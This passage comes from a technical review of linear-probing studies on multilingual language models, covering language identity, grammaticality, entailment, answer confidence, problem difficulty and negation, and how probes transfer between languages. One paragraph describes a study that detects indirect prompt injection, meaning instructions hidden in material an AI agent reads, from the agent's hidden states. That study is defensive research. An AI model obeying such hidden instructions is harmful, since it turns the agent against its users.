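These scores would make sense if the "final token" was usually an end marker or padding (filler that brings inputs in a batch to equal length) rather than part of the sentence. Every sentence would then have the same state at layer 0, so the probe would have to give them all the same label. In any one run it would score 100% on one language and 0% on the others, and each language's average over five runs would be a multiple of 20%. Llama-3.1-8B's scores are 20% for each language. OpenMath2-8B's are 20% for English, 0% for Spanish and Chinese, and 40%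 for French and German.

The Qwen scores are not multiples of 20%, but the three models have identical scores for Spanish (16.7%) and for Chinese, which suggests that their probes received only a few distinct states. If this reading is right, the final position held almost no information about the sentence at layer 0, so accuracy there had to be near chance regardless of how the model processes languages.

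A better baseline would be a probe on the average of the token vectors at layer 0, which could use every word in the sentence without attention. FastText, which came close to the probe's accuracy in the Multilingual BERT experiments, similarly applies a linear classifier to an average of vectors for words and parts of words. The jump would probably be far smaller with this baseline.

Two studies that average over tokens fit this expectation, although both start at layer 1 and so cannot measure the jump itself. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* trained a classifier on 200 language varieties in Llama 3.2 1B, with 5,000 sentences in each. The average F1 score was highest at layer 1, at 0.91, and never fell below 0.88 in the other 15 layers. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) also found the highest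 scores at the first layer. Both results are what one would expect if the words themselves reveal the language.

### Where a linear probe and nearest neighbours disagree

Lopo and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, with LaBSE, the embedding model trained on translation pairs. They tested the first, middle and last layers with a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier found the 256 reference sentences closest to a new sentence and chose the most common language among them. The reference set had 200 sentences in each of 204 languages. The table gives F1 scores in per cent on FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences.

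| Model and state | Classifier | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Linear | 94.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Nearest neighbours | 83.7 | 55.3 | 71.7 |
| LaBSE, average | Linear | 95.1 | 94.2 | 70.9 |
| LaBSE, average | Nearest neighbours | 88.4 | 78.9 | 3.9 |
| LaBSE, marker token | Linear | 93.5 | 93.0 | 30.0 |
| LaBSE, marker token | Nearest neighbours | 80.7 | 65.1 | 7.7 |

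From Qwen's first layer to its middle layer, the linear score drops by only 2.4 points, while the nearest-neighbour score drops by 28.4. Translations are also most similar in the middle layer, where their average cosine similarity is 0.92, compared with 0.59 at the first layer and 0.37 at the last. These averages cover only translations, so part of the 0.92 could come from a component that all states share.

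Lopo and colleagues think that linear probes may obscure a loss of language information in the middle layer. "Loss" is too strong, because a linear probe can still find the information there, but language contributes less to the overall distance between sentences. Linear scores measure whether the language is decodable, while nearest-neighbour scores measure whether states cluster by language. In this model, a flat curve for the linear scores is therefore compatible with a clear dip in the nearest-neighbour scores.

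The linear probe's score falls to 30.0% on LaBSE's marker token at the last layer, where training pushed translations together. The probe therefore does not identify languages well in every reasonable set of vectors, so its high scores in other models are informative about those models. The 30.0% is still far above chance for 204 languages, so the language remains partly decodable despite this training.

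The token position matters here too. A probe on the same layer scores 70.9% when it uses the average over tokens. With Multilingual BERT, averaging raised the linear probe's score by only 2.5 points.

### Do the language directions match the vocabulary?

Kim and Lee treat the probe's weight vector for each language as that language's direction. They asked whether this direction has anything to do with the model's words for that language. The measure works as follows:

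1. Take the probe's weight vector for each of the five languages at one layer.
2. Compute its cosine similarity with each token's row in the unembedding matrix.
3. Assign every token to the language with the highest similarity.
4. For each language, find the layer at which it receives the largest share of the vocabulary.
5. At that layer, count how many of the tokens assigned to the language actually belong to it.

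The last step identifies a token's language from its characters. A token with Chinese characters counts as Chinese, and accented letters distinguish between Spanish, French and German. The next table shows the resulting percentages.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B and OpenMath2-8B | Three Qwen models | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.9–70.2 | 52.6–55.9 | 65.0 |
| Chinese | 3.7–4.1 | 15.7–17.7 | 6.0 |
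| Spanish | 1.4–1.8 | 0.8–1.0 | 2.0 |
| French | 0.8–0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| German | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The directions that identify German almost perfectly are rarely closest to recognisably German tokens. Kim and Lee conclude that models distinguish languages by abstract structure rather than surface features. The Chinese figure averages 16.43% in the Qwen models and 3.90% in the Llama models. Kim and Lee attribute this difference to the larger amount of Chinese in Qwen's training data, which they think affected the geometry of the hidden states.

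The measure lacks a baseline, which undermines both conclusions. If the tokens were assigned at random, the percentage for Chinese would equal the share of Chinese tokens in the vocabulary. According to *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 25,000 Chinese tokens out of 151,000. That is 16.6%, almost exactly the figure Kim and Lee found.

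The individual Qwen models allow a stricter check. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 34,900 tokens, or 23.1% of the vocabulary, are closest to the Chinese direction. About 6,200 of these (17.7%) are Chinese, which is 25% of all the Chinese tokens. Chinese tokens are therefore about as likely as tokens in general to be closest to the Chinese direction. The same calculation gives similar results for the other two models.

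| Model | Share of all tokens closest to the Chinese direction | Share of Chinese tokens closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | about 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.4% | about 54% |
| OpenR1-7B | 67.4% | about 65% |

One would expect this if the Chinese direction were unrelated to Chinese tokens. The difference between Qwen and Llama may then come from their vocabularies rather than the geometry of their hidden states. Counting the Chinese tokens in Llama's vocabulary by the same character rules would test this.

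English probably isn't an exception either. Most Spanish, French and German words have no accents, so a rule based on characters would presumably count "casa" and "Haus" as English. The English figure also varies by no more than about three points within each family, even though the share of the vocabulary closest to the English direction ranges from 26% to 61%, which again suggests that the figure reflects a property of the vocabulary.

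The layer at which the vocabulary share peaks is also hard to interpret. For German, the peak is at the last layer in three models and at one of the first two layers in two others. In three cases (Spanish in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, English in OpenR1-7B and German in GPT-OSS-20B), the peak is apparently at layer 0. The probe cannot identify languages there, so its weights do not define a useful language direction.

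The remaining finding is that a direction can identify a language well without pointing towards that language's tokens. The probe's training never involves the unembedding matrix, so there is no reason to expect the two to align. The step that assigns tokens to languages also has no minimum similarity, so even a token nearly perpendicular to all five directions is assigned to a language. The logit lens may miss directions that don't point towards their language's tokens. Interventions would be needed to test whether the model uses these directions.

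### Script, words and other surface cues

The probe's accuracy could still come from surface features, despite the low vocabulary match. In full sentences, a token such as "the", "der" or "¿" is often enough to identify the language, and attention could carry information about that token to the final position without making the state there resemble the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Bayazit and colleagues list script, tokenisation and the type of text as factors that can be mistaken for language identity. The test is also easy because it uses only five well-known languages.

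Script is decodable even when the language stays the same. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes in Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish native-script and Latin-letter versions of 900 sentences. They did this for Hindi and for Arabic, and accuracy was nearly perfect in the later layers. A probe that separates Hindi from English may therefore be detecting only the script.

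The same probes were near chance in the early layers, which is odd because Gurgurov and colleagues averaged over tokens. The two versions of a sentence share few tokens, so their averages should differ from the start. Poor training is one possible cause. Hidden states usually have much smaller norms in early layers, and a probe can learn very slowly from them unless the researcher rescales them, as Kim and Lee did. Without rescaling, accuracy can rise across layers because the norms grow, even if the states contain no more information about language.

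Script also affects neurons that researchers have called language-specific. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) automatically converted sentences in many non-Latin scripts into Latin letters, then identified the neurons associated with each language separately for the original and converted text. The two sets overlapped little in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Automatic conversion can produce text that is rare in a model's training data, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a neuron that is active for Hindi only in its usual script probably does not represent Hindi itself.

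Closely related languages that share a script are harder to identify. In the experiment with 200 varieties, Thai, the only language in the dataset with Thai script, had an F1 score of 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer. Hindi, which shares the Devanagari script with several other languages in the dataset, scored only 0.74 to 0.77. Galician and Asturian, two close relatives of Spanish and Portuguese, scored between 0.84 and 0.89. A distinctive script makes the task easier, but the probe can also distinguish languages that share one, since recognising the Latin alphabet alone would give a score far below 0.84.

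Thai and the Chinese in Kim and Lee's study each have a script unique among the languages tested, but their results also contrast. Thai gets nearly perfect scores with averages over tokens, while Chinese was usually the hardest language at the final position. Averages may retain more direct evidence of the characters in the input, but the two studies also differ in models and languages, so the comparison is only suggestive.

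A dip in the middle layers may also be easier to detect when the languages are related. Lopo and colleagues repeated their test on NusaX, a dataset made up mostly of regional Indonesian languages written in Latin script. The linear score in Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 95.6% at the first layer to 87.1% at the middle layer, a drop of 8.5 points compared with 2.4 on FLORES-200. But relatedness cannot be the whole explanation, because in Llama 3.2 1B the F1 score for Spanish rose from 0.93 at layer 1 to 0.97 at layer 8. One difference is that Llama officially supports Spanish, whereas Lopo and colleagues suspect that Qwen saw little or nothing of the NusaX languages in training.

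The type of text can also mislead a classifier. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* compares short strings adapted from news sites with the mean states of Portuguese, Spanish and French speeches in the European Parliament. At layer 8, all the clearly Portuguese strings were closest to the Portuguese mean, but at the last layer 97% of them were closest to the French mean. The speeches were still closest to their own language's mean 99% of the time, so a test on speeches alone would have missed the problem.

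The best control for words and characters is to keep the text constant. The same paper uses 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). The researchers put a Spanish or Portuguese sentence before each string, then averaged the states over the string alone. The averaged tokens are the same in either case, so only context brought in by attention can change the average.

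The preceding sentence shifted the strings relative to the language means, slightly in the first and last layers and more in between. So a state in the middle layers can carry information about the surrounding language that its own token does not provide. This would be easy to miss in an accuracy curve, which is nearly flat because the words alone identify most languages at layer 1. However, the preceding sentences did not always have the same meaning in each language, so some of the shift may be due to their content.

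## Grammaticality, entailment and confidence: probes trained in one language and tested in others

A layer from which a probe can identify the input language may still represent other properties in much the same way in every language. Three studies from 2026 tested this by training a probe in one language and applying it to others. The studies probed for whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether the model's own answer to a question is correct.

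### Grammaticality

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) started with 50,000 English sentences from newspapers and books. They damaged each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words, then trained a linear probe on the last token's state to tell the originals from the damaged copies. For each model, they picked the layer where the probe did best on held-out English sentences of the same kind, so the test languages did not influence the choice.

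They then tested the probe on collections of acceptable and unacceptable sentences in English and six other languages. Their baseline was the average log-probability the model gives to a sentence's tokens, since ungrammatical text should be less likely. The table gives the probe's AUROC, with the baseline's in brackets. The English column uses BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a small change breaks a grammatical rule.

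| Model and layer | English | Swedish | Dutch | Italian | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 10 of 16 | 0.73–0.74 (0.61) | 0.68 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.58) | 0.59 (0.58) | 0.59 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.57) | 0.57 (0.55) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 11 of 32 | 0.76 (0.60–0.61) | 0.74 (0.65) | 0.65 (0.62) | 0.65 (0.61) | 0.58 (0.46) | 0.63 (0.59) | 0.60 (0.57) |
| Gemma-2-2B, 8 of 26 | 0.77 (0.58) | 0.69 (0.64) | 0.62 (0.61) | 0.62 (0.55) | 0.61 (0.46) | 0.61 (0.59) | 0.63 (0.57) |
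| Gemma-2-9B, 18 of 42 | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.83 (0.66) | 0.73 (0.63) | 0.70 (0.56) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.70 (0.59) | 0.67 (0.58) |

Outside English, the probe matched or beat the baseline in all 24 comparisons, but some of these wins mean little. The Russian baseline is below 0.5, worse than random guessing, so the models tended to give unacceptable Russian sentences higher probabilities than acceptable ones.

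The baseline did better when the task was to choose between two versions of the same sentence, which mostly removes differences in topic and length. It was more accurate than the probe in all four models on Dutch pairs (75 to 86%, compared with 69 to 84%), but less accurate in all four on Chinese pairs.

How well the probe transfers also depends heavily on the model. The normalised transfer score from English to Dutch is about 0.4 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B. The Dutch benchmark is a counterpart of BLiMP, so scores on the two are roughly comparable.

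The same calculation makes no sense for Swedish, where Gemma-2-9B's probe scores higher than it does in English. The Swedish benchmark is probably easier for this probe. Its creators made sentences ungrammatical by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words, and the probe's training data was made with very similar edits. High scores in Swedish are therefore weaker evidence of a general representation of grammaticality than the lower scores in Dutch.

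The probe did worse than the probability baseline on English pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible, so it seems to detect something other than plausibility.

### Is English a better training language?

Wang and colleagues also trained probes in the other six languages, but only for Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of training language (rows) and test language (columns).

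| Trained in | Swedish | Dutch | Italian | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Swedish | – | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Dutch | 0.60 | – | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 0.53 | – | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 | – | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.56 | – | 0.54 |
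| Chinese | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | – |

They suggest that English works best because it dominates both the training text and the model's representations. But the probes also differed in their training data. The English probe was trained on damaged copies of ordinary text, while the others were trained on the benchmarks themselves. Those benchmarks range from 8,776 sentences in Italian to 80,000 in Chinese. In the Italian one, 84% of the sentences are grammatical, which leaves only about 1,400 ungrammatical examples.

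The Swedish row is the most informative because the Swedish data most resemble the English data. The Swedish-trained probe scores within 0.01 of the English-trained one in Dutch, Italian and Chinese, and clearly lower only in Russian and Japanese.

Still, differences between the datasets can't easily explain everything. The Chinese benchmark is about as large as the English training set, yet Chinese-trained probes have the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues also trained an English probe on BLiMP, whose errors break specific rules, and the probe separated damaged English sentences from the originals with an AUROC of at least 0.97. A probe trained on a narrow benchmark can therefore still generalise, at least within English.

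Training a probe on Swedish or Japanese text damaged in the same way as the English text would help to separate the two explanations. The table also lacks within-language scores, so the 0.50 from Dutch to Japanese could mean that the model represents grammaticality differently in the two languages, or that the Dutch probe never learned much about it. The table doesn't include English as a test language either, and that is where an English-dominated representation should help the other probes most.

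### Entailment

Natural-language inference is the task of labelling pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If "A dog is running" is true, then "An animal is moving" must be true (entailment), "No dog is running" must be false (contradiction), and "The dog is brown" could be either (neutral). Ramos Fernandez (2026) studied this task in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese for a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*.

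The thesis compares two models. Olmo 3 7B Instruct learned almost entirely from English text, because its developers filtered out other languages. Tiny Aya Global, with 3.35 billion parameters, was designed to be multilingual. English makes up 13.8% of its training data, and each of the other three languages tested makes up less than 2%. The sentence pairs come from SICK, an English dataset, and its translations into the other three languages. In each language, Ramos Fernandez trained probes on 4,439 pairs and tested them on 4,906. The probes used the state of the last prompt token at every layer.

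He also asked the models directly for a one-word label, with the prompt in the language of the sentences. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Always answering "neutral" would score 0.24, or 0.26 in Japanese.

| Model and method | English | Spanish | Dutch | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, prompting | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Olmo, probe at last layer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
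| Aya, prompting | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Aya, probe at last layer | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

For the control task, he gave each noun a random label and gave every pair the label of its first noun. Selectivity was about −0.2 in the earliest layers of Olmo, became positive around layers 10 to 12, and levelled off in the middle and later layers. At the last layer it was 0.26 in English, 0.22 in Spanish, 0.16 in Dutch and 0.14 in Japanese. Aya's curves had a similar shape but stayed closer together, at about 0.14 to 0.16, because its control probes performed better.

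The negative selectivity means only that the first noun's label was easier to decode than the entailment label. This doesn't establish Ramos Fernandez's conclusion that the early layers have no inherent ability to recognise entailment.

The control task also does not detect a shortcut in the data. In English, the two sentences share on average 61% of their words in entailment pairs, 66% in contradiction pairs and only 36% in neutral pairs. The Japanese figures are 61%, 55% and 27%. A probe that measures word overlap could therefore recognise many neutral pairs in any of the four languages, and words like "not" could help it separate contradiction from entailment. Ramos Fernandez acknowledges such cues, but measuring how much of the 0.82 to 0.90 they explain would require a classifier given only overlap and negation.

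### What probes recover and prompts do not

The thesis's largest gap between probing and prompting is in Olmo's Japanese results, where the probe scores 0.82 and prompting scores 0.17. In its prompted answers, Olmo rarely gave the label "neutral" when it should have. Its F1 for that label was 0.05, although 62% of the Japanese pairs are neutral. Unusable answers can't explain the gap, because only 125 of the 4,906 responses failed to match a label, and Ramos Fernandez left them out of the score.

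The probe was trained on thousands of labelled Japanese pairs, while Olmo was given an instruction and no examples, so comparing them doesn't establish that Olmo computes the relation between the Japanese sentences but can't express it, though this is possible. The probe could have learned which patterns go with which label even if Olmo never connected those patterns with the Japanese word for "neutral". It could also have relied on word overlap, which helps predict the label whether or not Olmo computes entailment.

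A fairer test of Olmo's Japanese ability would include a few labelled examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues did this for grammaticality in English, and the probe still outperformed prompting in every model and dataset. Their smaller models scored near chance on BLiMP when prompted, but this may be because they struggle to learn from examples in a prompt rather than because they know little grammar.

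A probe trained only on English labels has no more Japanese supervision than the prompted model. When trained this way, Olmo's probes did badly in Japanese too.

### Japanese as a source and as a target

Ramos Fernandez applied each probe directly to the other three languages and plotted the results for every layer and transfer direction. In Olmo, probes trained in the early layers barely worked in other languages. In the middle and late layers, probes trained in English, Spanish or Dutch mostly worked in the other two, except when English-trained probes were tested in Dutch. Japanese-trained probes worked well in the other languages in the middle layers, but probes trained in those languages did badly in Japanese in every layer.

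His explanation is that English, Spanish and Dutch share an alphabet and many related words. A probe trained in one of them can partly rely on features that depend on these similarities and are useless in Japanese. A Japanese-trained probe can't learn those features, so it has to rely on something all four languages share.

Differences in labels could also contribute to the asymmetry. The Japanese translators relabelled the pairs, and only 86.6% of their labels match the English ones. When Ramos Fernandez used the original English labels instead, most results hardly changed, but Olmo's Japanese-trained probes transferred less well.

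Misplaced thresholds could also explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other. Suppose each probe scores "yes" sentences in its own language at 1 and "no" sentences at −3, with a threshold of zero. Suppose also that the offset between the languages lowers every score by 2 when the English probe is applied to Japanese sentences and raises every score by 2 when the Japanese probe is applied to English ones. The English probe then scores Japanese sentences at −1 and −5, so it classifies them all as "no". The Japanese probe scores English sentences at 3 and −1, so it classifies them all correctly. This can happen even if both probes have exactly the same weights.

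Aya was expected to have more uniform representations than Olmo, but its direct transfer was worse. Aya's scores varied sharply between neighbouring layers and often fell below the majority baseline. Ramos Fernandez then trained each transferred probe for only two passes through the data in the new language. Aya's scores rose sharply, and the probes still worked in their original language. The cosine similarity between each probe's old and new weights was at least 0.998.

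This pattern fits an offset between languages. A cosine of 0.998 allows the weights to turn by 3.6 degrees. If the weight vectors have length 1, that turn can shift the score of every sentence in the new language by up to 0.06 times the distance between the language means. With means 20 units apart, the shift can reach 1.3 units, enough to move sentences that were one unit on the wrong side of the threshold to the right side. The thesis doesn't test this by centring the states or reporting a score that doesn't depend on the threshold. The retraining also used labels in the new language, so the improved scores don't measure zero-shot transfer.

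Probes trained separately in different languages ended up with similar weights. In the middle layers, their cosine similarity reached 0.7 to 0.8 among English, Spanish and Dutch, and about 0.6 for pairs that included Japanese. Ramos Fernandez worries that this may reflect a general similarity between translations, because all four probes learned from the same sentence pairs. His control probes provide some evidence against this, since they also learned from translated pairs with shared labels but their similarity in Olmo stayed below 0.2.

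### Confidence in an answer

Confidence estimation means predicting how likely a model's answer is to be correct. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe to do this in French and tested it in Spanish, English, Polish, Russian and Japanese. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with open-ended questions from MKQA, a general knowledge dataset, and Global-MMLU, which is based on an exam-style benchmark. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was correct.

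The probe takes a weighted average of the states from all layers and learns the weights in French, so no test-language data was needed to choose a layer. The table gives the AUROC for the state of the last answer token. The number in brackets is the difference from a probe trained in the test language itself, and it is negative where the French-trained probe was worse.

| Test language | Llama, MKQA | Llama, Global-MMLU | Qwen, MKQA | Qwen, Global-MMLU |
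|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.77 (−0.04) | 0.78 (0.00) | 0.82 (−0.01) | 0.74 (−0.03) |
| English | 0.76 (−0.02) | 0.75 (−0.02) | 0.70 (−0.08) | 0.72 (−0.04) |
| Polish | 0.74 (−0.05) | 0.77 (+0.01) | 0.73 (−0.09) | 0.75 (−0.04) |
| Russian | 0.78 (−0.05) | 0.73 (−0.06) | 0.80 (+0.01) | 0.72 (−0.08) |
| Japanese | 0.77 (−0.03) | 0.72 (−0.01) | 0.64 (−0.23) | 0.72 (−0.07) |

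This design is the most informative of the three because a probe trained in the test language shows how much a probe can recover in that language. In most cases, the French-trained probe performs almost as well.

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that transfer broadly follows linguistic distance, with the best results between languages of the same family branch and script. On average, the gap is smallest for Spanish and largest for Japanese. But the Japanese average depends on one result, a drop of 0.23 in Qwen, and without it would be similar to the averages for English and Polish. An English-trained probe lost only 0.09 in the same setting, so transfer to Japanese was possible even there.

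Script has no consistent effect either. Polish and Russian are both Slavic languages, but only Polish uses the Latin alphabet. Polish had the smaller gap for both models on Global-MMLU, but on MKQA Russian had the smaller gap for Qwen and the two languages tied for Llama.

The study also shows that English has no general advantage as a training language, at least for confidence in these two models. Across Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese, the average gap is about 0.05 for French-trained probes and 0.06 for English-trained ones. This comparison is much cleaner than the one for grammaticality because the questions are the same in every language.

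A probe can have a good AUROC and still give unusable confidence values. Expected calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so it should be close to zero. For Llama on MKQA, it was 0.11 in French but 0.54 in Spanish, even though the Spanish AUROC was fairly good at 0.77. Kyriakou and colleagues attribute calibration problems mainly to differences in the model's accuracy between languages. That doesn't explain the gap here, because Llama answered 27% of the questions correctly in French and 24% in Spanish. A shift of all Spanish scores in the same direction would explain both the high calibration error and the good AUROC.

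The French-trained probe also compares less favourably with other confidence estimators than the AUROC table suggests. In Qwen, the average probability of the tokens in an answer, which requires no training, had a higher AUROC than the probe in seven of the ten comparisons outside French. On Japanese MKQA questions, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the probe. The probe was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.20 on Spanish MKQA questions, compared with 0.61 for token probability. Rescaling token probability on a few labelled answers might reduce this advantage.

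The confidence that Qwen stated as a number when asked ranked answers about as well as the probe did. The probe did better in four of the ten comparisons, tied in three and did worse in three. By contrast, the thesis on entailment found a large gap between probes and prompts, but its probes had labels in the test language.

Kyriakou and colleagues also tried to find which layers matter. Removing middle layers from the probe's average lowered its scores, while removing late layers sometimes improved transfer. But a probe that weighted all layers equally did about as well as the original, because each layer's state contains most of what earlier layers added. Removing a layer from the probe's input also doesn't change the model, so it can't show whether the model uses the information.

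### Transfer in both directions at every layer

Averaging results across layers hides how transfer changes with depth. For *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how difficult a maths problem was for human competitors. They trained a separate probe at every layer for each of 21 languages and tested it in all the others. They scored the predictions by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly.

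| Model | Layers | Same language: score | Same language: best layer | Other languages: score | Other languages: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.822 | 30.1 | 0.783 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.805 | 22.6 | 0.771 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.797 | 12.1 | 0.761 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.849 | 14.3 | 0.783 | 8.6 |

The best layers are averages over languages or language pairs. In all four models, probes worked best in other languages at an earlier layer than in the language they were trained in. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, using the best same-language layer for transfer lowered the correlation by 0.177, while using the best transfer layer for same-language tests lowered scores by only 0.014.

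Transfer must be poor in late layers either because the direction that best predicts difficulty differs between languages or because other variation in the new language interferes with it. A simple offset can't be the cause, because it would leave the ranking unchanged. Civelli and colleagues describe this as a shared early representation that later becomes language-specific. The depth that counts as "later" varies a lot, though, since same-language performance in Qwen3-8B peaks before the middle of the network.

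How well a probe transfers between two languages can depend on the direction. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses probes to detect whether an AI agent has encountered *indirect prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. It reports transfer between English and Chinese at all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Transfer from English to Chinese peaked at layer 2 and was less stable in the middle layers. Transfer from Chinese to English stayed strong in later layers and was better than the reverse at 31 layers.

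Taking both directions together, transfer between English and Chinese was best at layers 23 to 26. At layer 25, the English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese, while the Chinese-trained probe had 0.976 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. For problem difficulty, probes on the same model transferred best around layer 9. Probes at a given layer can therefore transfer well for one property and poorly for another, which makes it hard to single out certain layers of a model as language-neutral.

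### What successful transfer can rest on

A probe may transfer because it uses something that translation leaves unchanged. In maths problems, for example, numbers and formulas usually stay the same. A probe could partly predict difficulty from a problem's length or the number of symbols in it, which would work as well in Swahili as in English. In the confidence experiment, some answers are names and others are numbers. If the model gets numerical questions wrong more often, a probe could learn to rate answers that end in a digit as more likely to be wrong. Testing names and numbers separately would show how much this matters.

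Punctuation raises a similar problem when researchers probe the final token. In the grammaticality experiment, that token was usually a punctuation mark, so its state may partly reflect how the sentence ends. The agents' records in the prompt-injection experiment may also contain tool names and code that are identical in English and Chinese, which might explain why transfer peaked as early as layer 2.

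In translated datasets, a test item may also be a translation of a training item. Civelli and colleagues avoided this by assigning each problem to training or testing before using its translations. Even then, the training and test problems come from the same competitions and can share quirks unrelated to the property being probed.

*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) compares probes on a multilingual encoder with baseline classifiers that use only word frequencies. The best probe classified Arabic questions by type with 85.7% accuracy, below the baselines' 90.9% and 97.4%. In English, the best probe was well ahead, with 97.3% against 83.6%. The probe's accuracy in Arabic is therefore no evidence that the encoder represents question type abstractly, but the English result is harder to dismiss.

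Choosing the layer on the test data makes transfer look better than it is, because the highest of 36 scores is usually slightly inflated by chance. The prompt-injection experiment used layer 25, chosen by averaging the two transfer scores, and Civelli and colleagues picked the best layer separately for every language pair. The bias is probably small compared with the drop of 0.177 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, but it could matter for gaps of 0.01 or 0.02.

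Choosing the layer in the training language, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this bias but can underestimate transfer. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Civelli and colleagues would usually have chosen a layer near 30 this way, where the average correlation in other languages was about 0.61 instead of 0.78. A third option is to choose the layer using some languages and report results for others.

### Why failed transfer is hard to interpret

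Before asking why a probe fails in a new language, one has to check that it works in the language it was trained in. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tests transfer between 17 languages, or 272 combinations of training and test language, with 180 training examples in almost every language. Four of the probes were at or below chance in their own language. With all 17 languages included, transfer seemed to depend strongly on how different the languages' grammars are. Without those four, grammatical distance explained only 22% of the variation, half as much as before, so much of its apparent effect came from probes that didn't work even in their own language.

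A probe can also work well in its training language but fail in another because of how it was trained. For example, on Qwen's Japanese MKQA results, the French-trained probe of Kyriakou and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.64, but a simpler one, which uses the difference between the average states of correct and incorrect answers, reached 0.83. A probe trained in Japanese reached 0.87. The model clearly had a direction that worked in both French and Japanese, which the first probe did not capture. The simpler probe isn't better in general, since it scored just 0.52 on the Japanese Global-MMLU questions.

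Two languages can have the same internal structure even though no probe transfers directly between them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) shows how this might happen in models trained separately. The researchers took states from an English-only model, rotated them, and inserted them into models trained only on French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese. Each inserted state was meant to push the receiving model towards a different fact, such as the capital of another country. This worked in 66 to 85% of cases, compared with 76 to 98% when the state came from the receiving model itself.

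Without the rotation, there is no reason to expect a probe from the English model to work in the Japanese one, because the two models have no common coordinates. Languages inside a single multilingual model could be misaligned in a milder way, and direct transfer would then understate what they share. However, a fitted rotation also makes the test easier to pass. The later layers of a multilingual model apply the same weights to every language, so information that needs a different rotation for each language is less useful to them than information that lies along a common direction.

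## Negation: a shared direction checked by intervention

If a probe trained on one language works in another, its direction separates the labels in both languages, but the model may not use that direction. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested whether negation directions transfer between languages and whether models use them. They trained probes to tell negated sentences from affirmative ones, then altered the same models' hidden states during translation to see whether a direction from one language could add or remove negation in another.

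Negation suits this test because languages express it with unrelated words in different positions. The English "not" follows an auxiliary verb, the Vietnamese "không" and the Chinese "不" come before the predicate, and the French "ne" and "pas" surround the verb. A negation probe therefore can't transfer by detecting a token that all these languages share, as a probe for the difficulty of maths problems might by detecting numbers and symbols.

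### Matched pairs and probes

Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to generate 350 pairs of short sentences in each of the four languages. The sentences in a pair differ only in the negation marker, as in "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". In each language, they used 150 pairs to extract directions and train probes, 100 for evaluation and choosing settings, and 100 for the final test. No predicate appears in more than one of these sets.

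Each predicate occurs equally often with and without negation, so a probe cannot infer the label from the predicate's meaning. The model also generated the pairs separately in each language, which avoids testing the probe on translations of its training sentences.

The six models are Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, all trained to follow instructions. The states come from the first token of the negated predicate ("finish" in the example) and the last token of the sentence, usually a full stop. The French verb stands between "ne" and "pas", so at the verb a left-to-right model has processed "ne" but not "pas".

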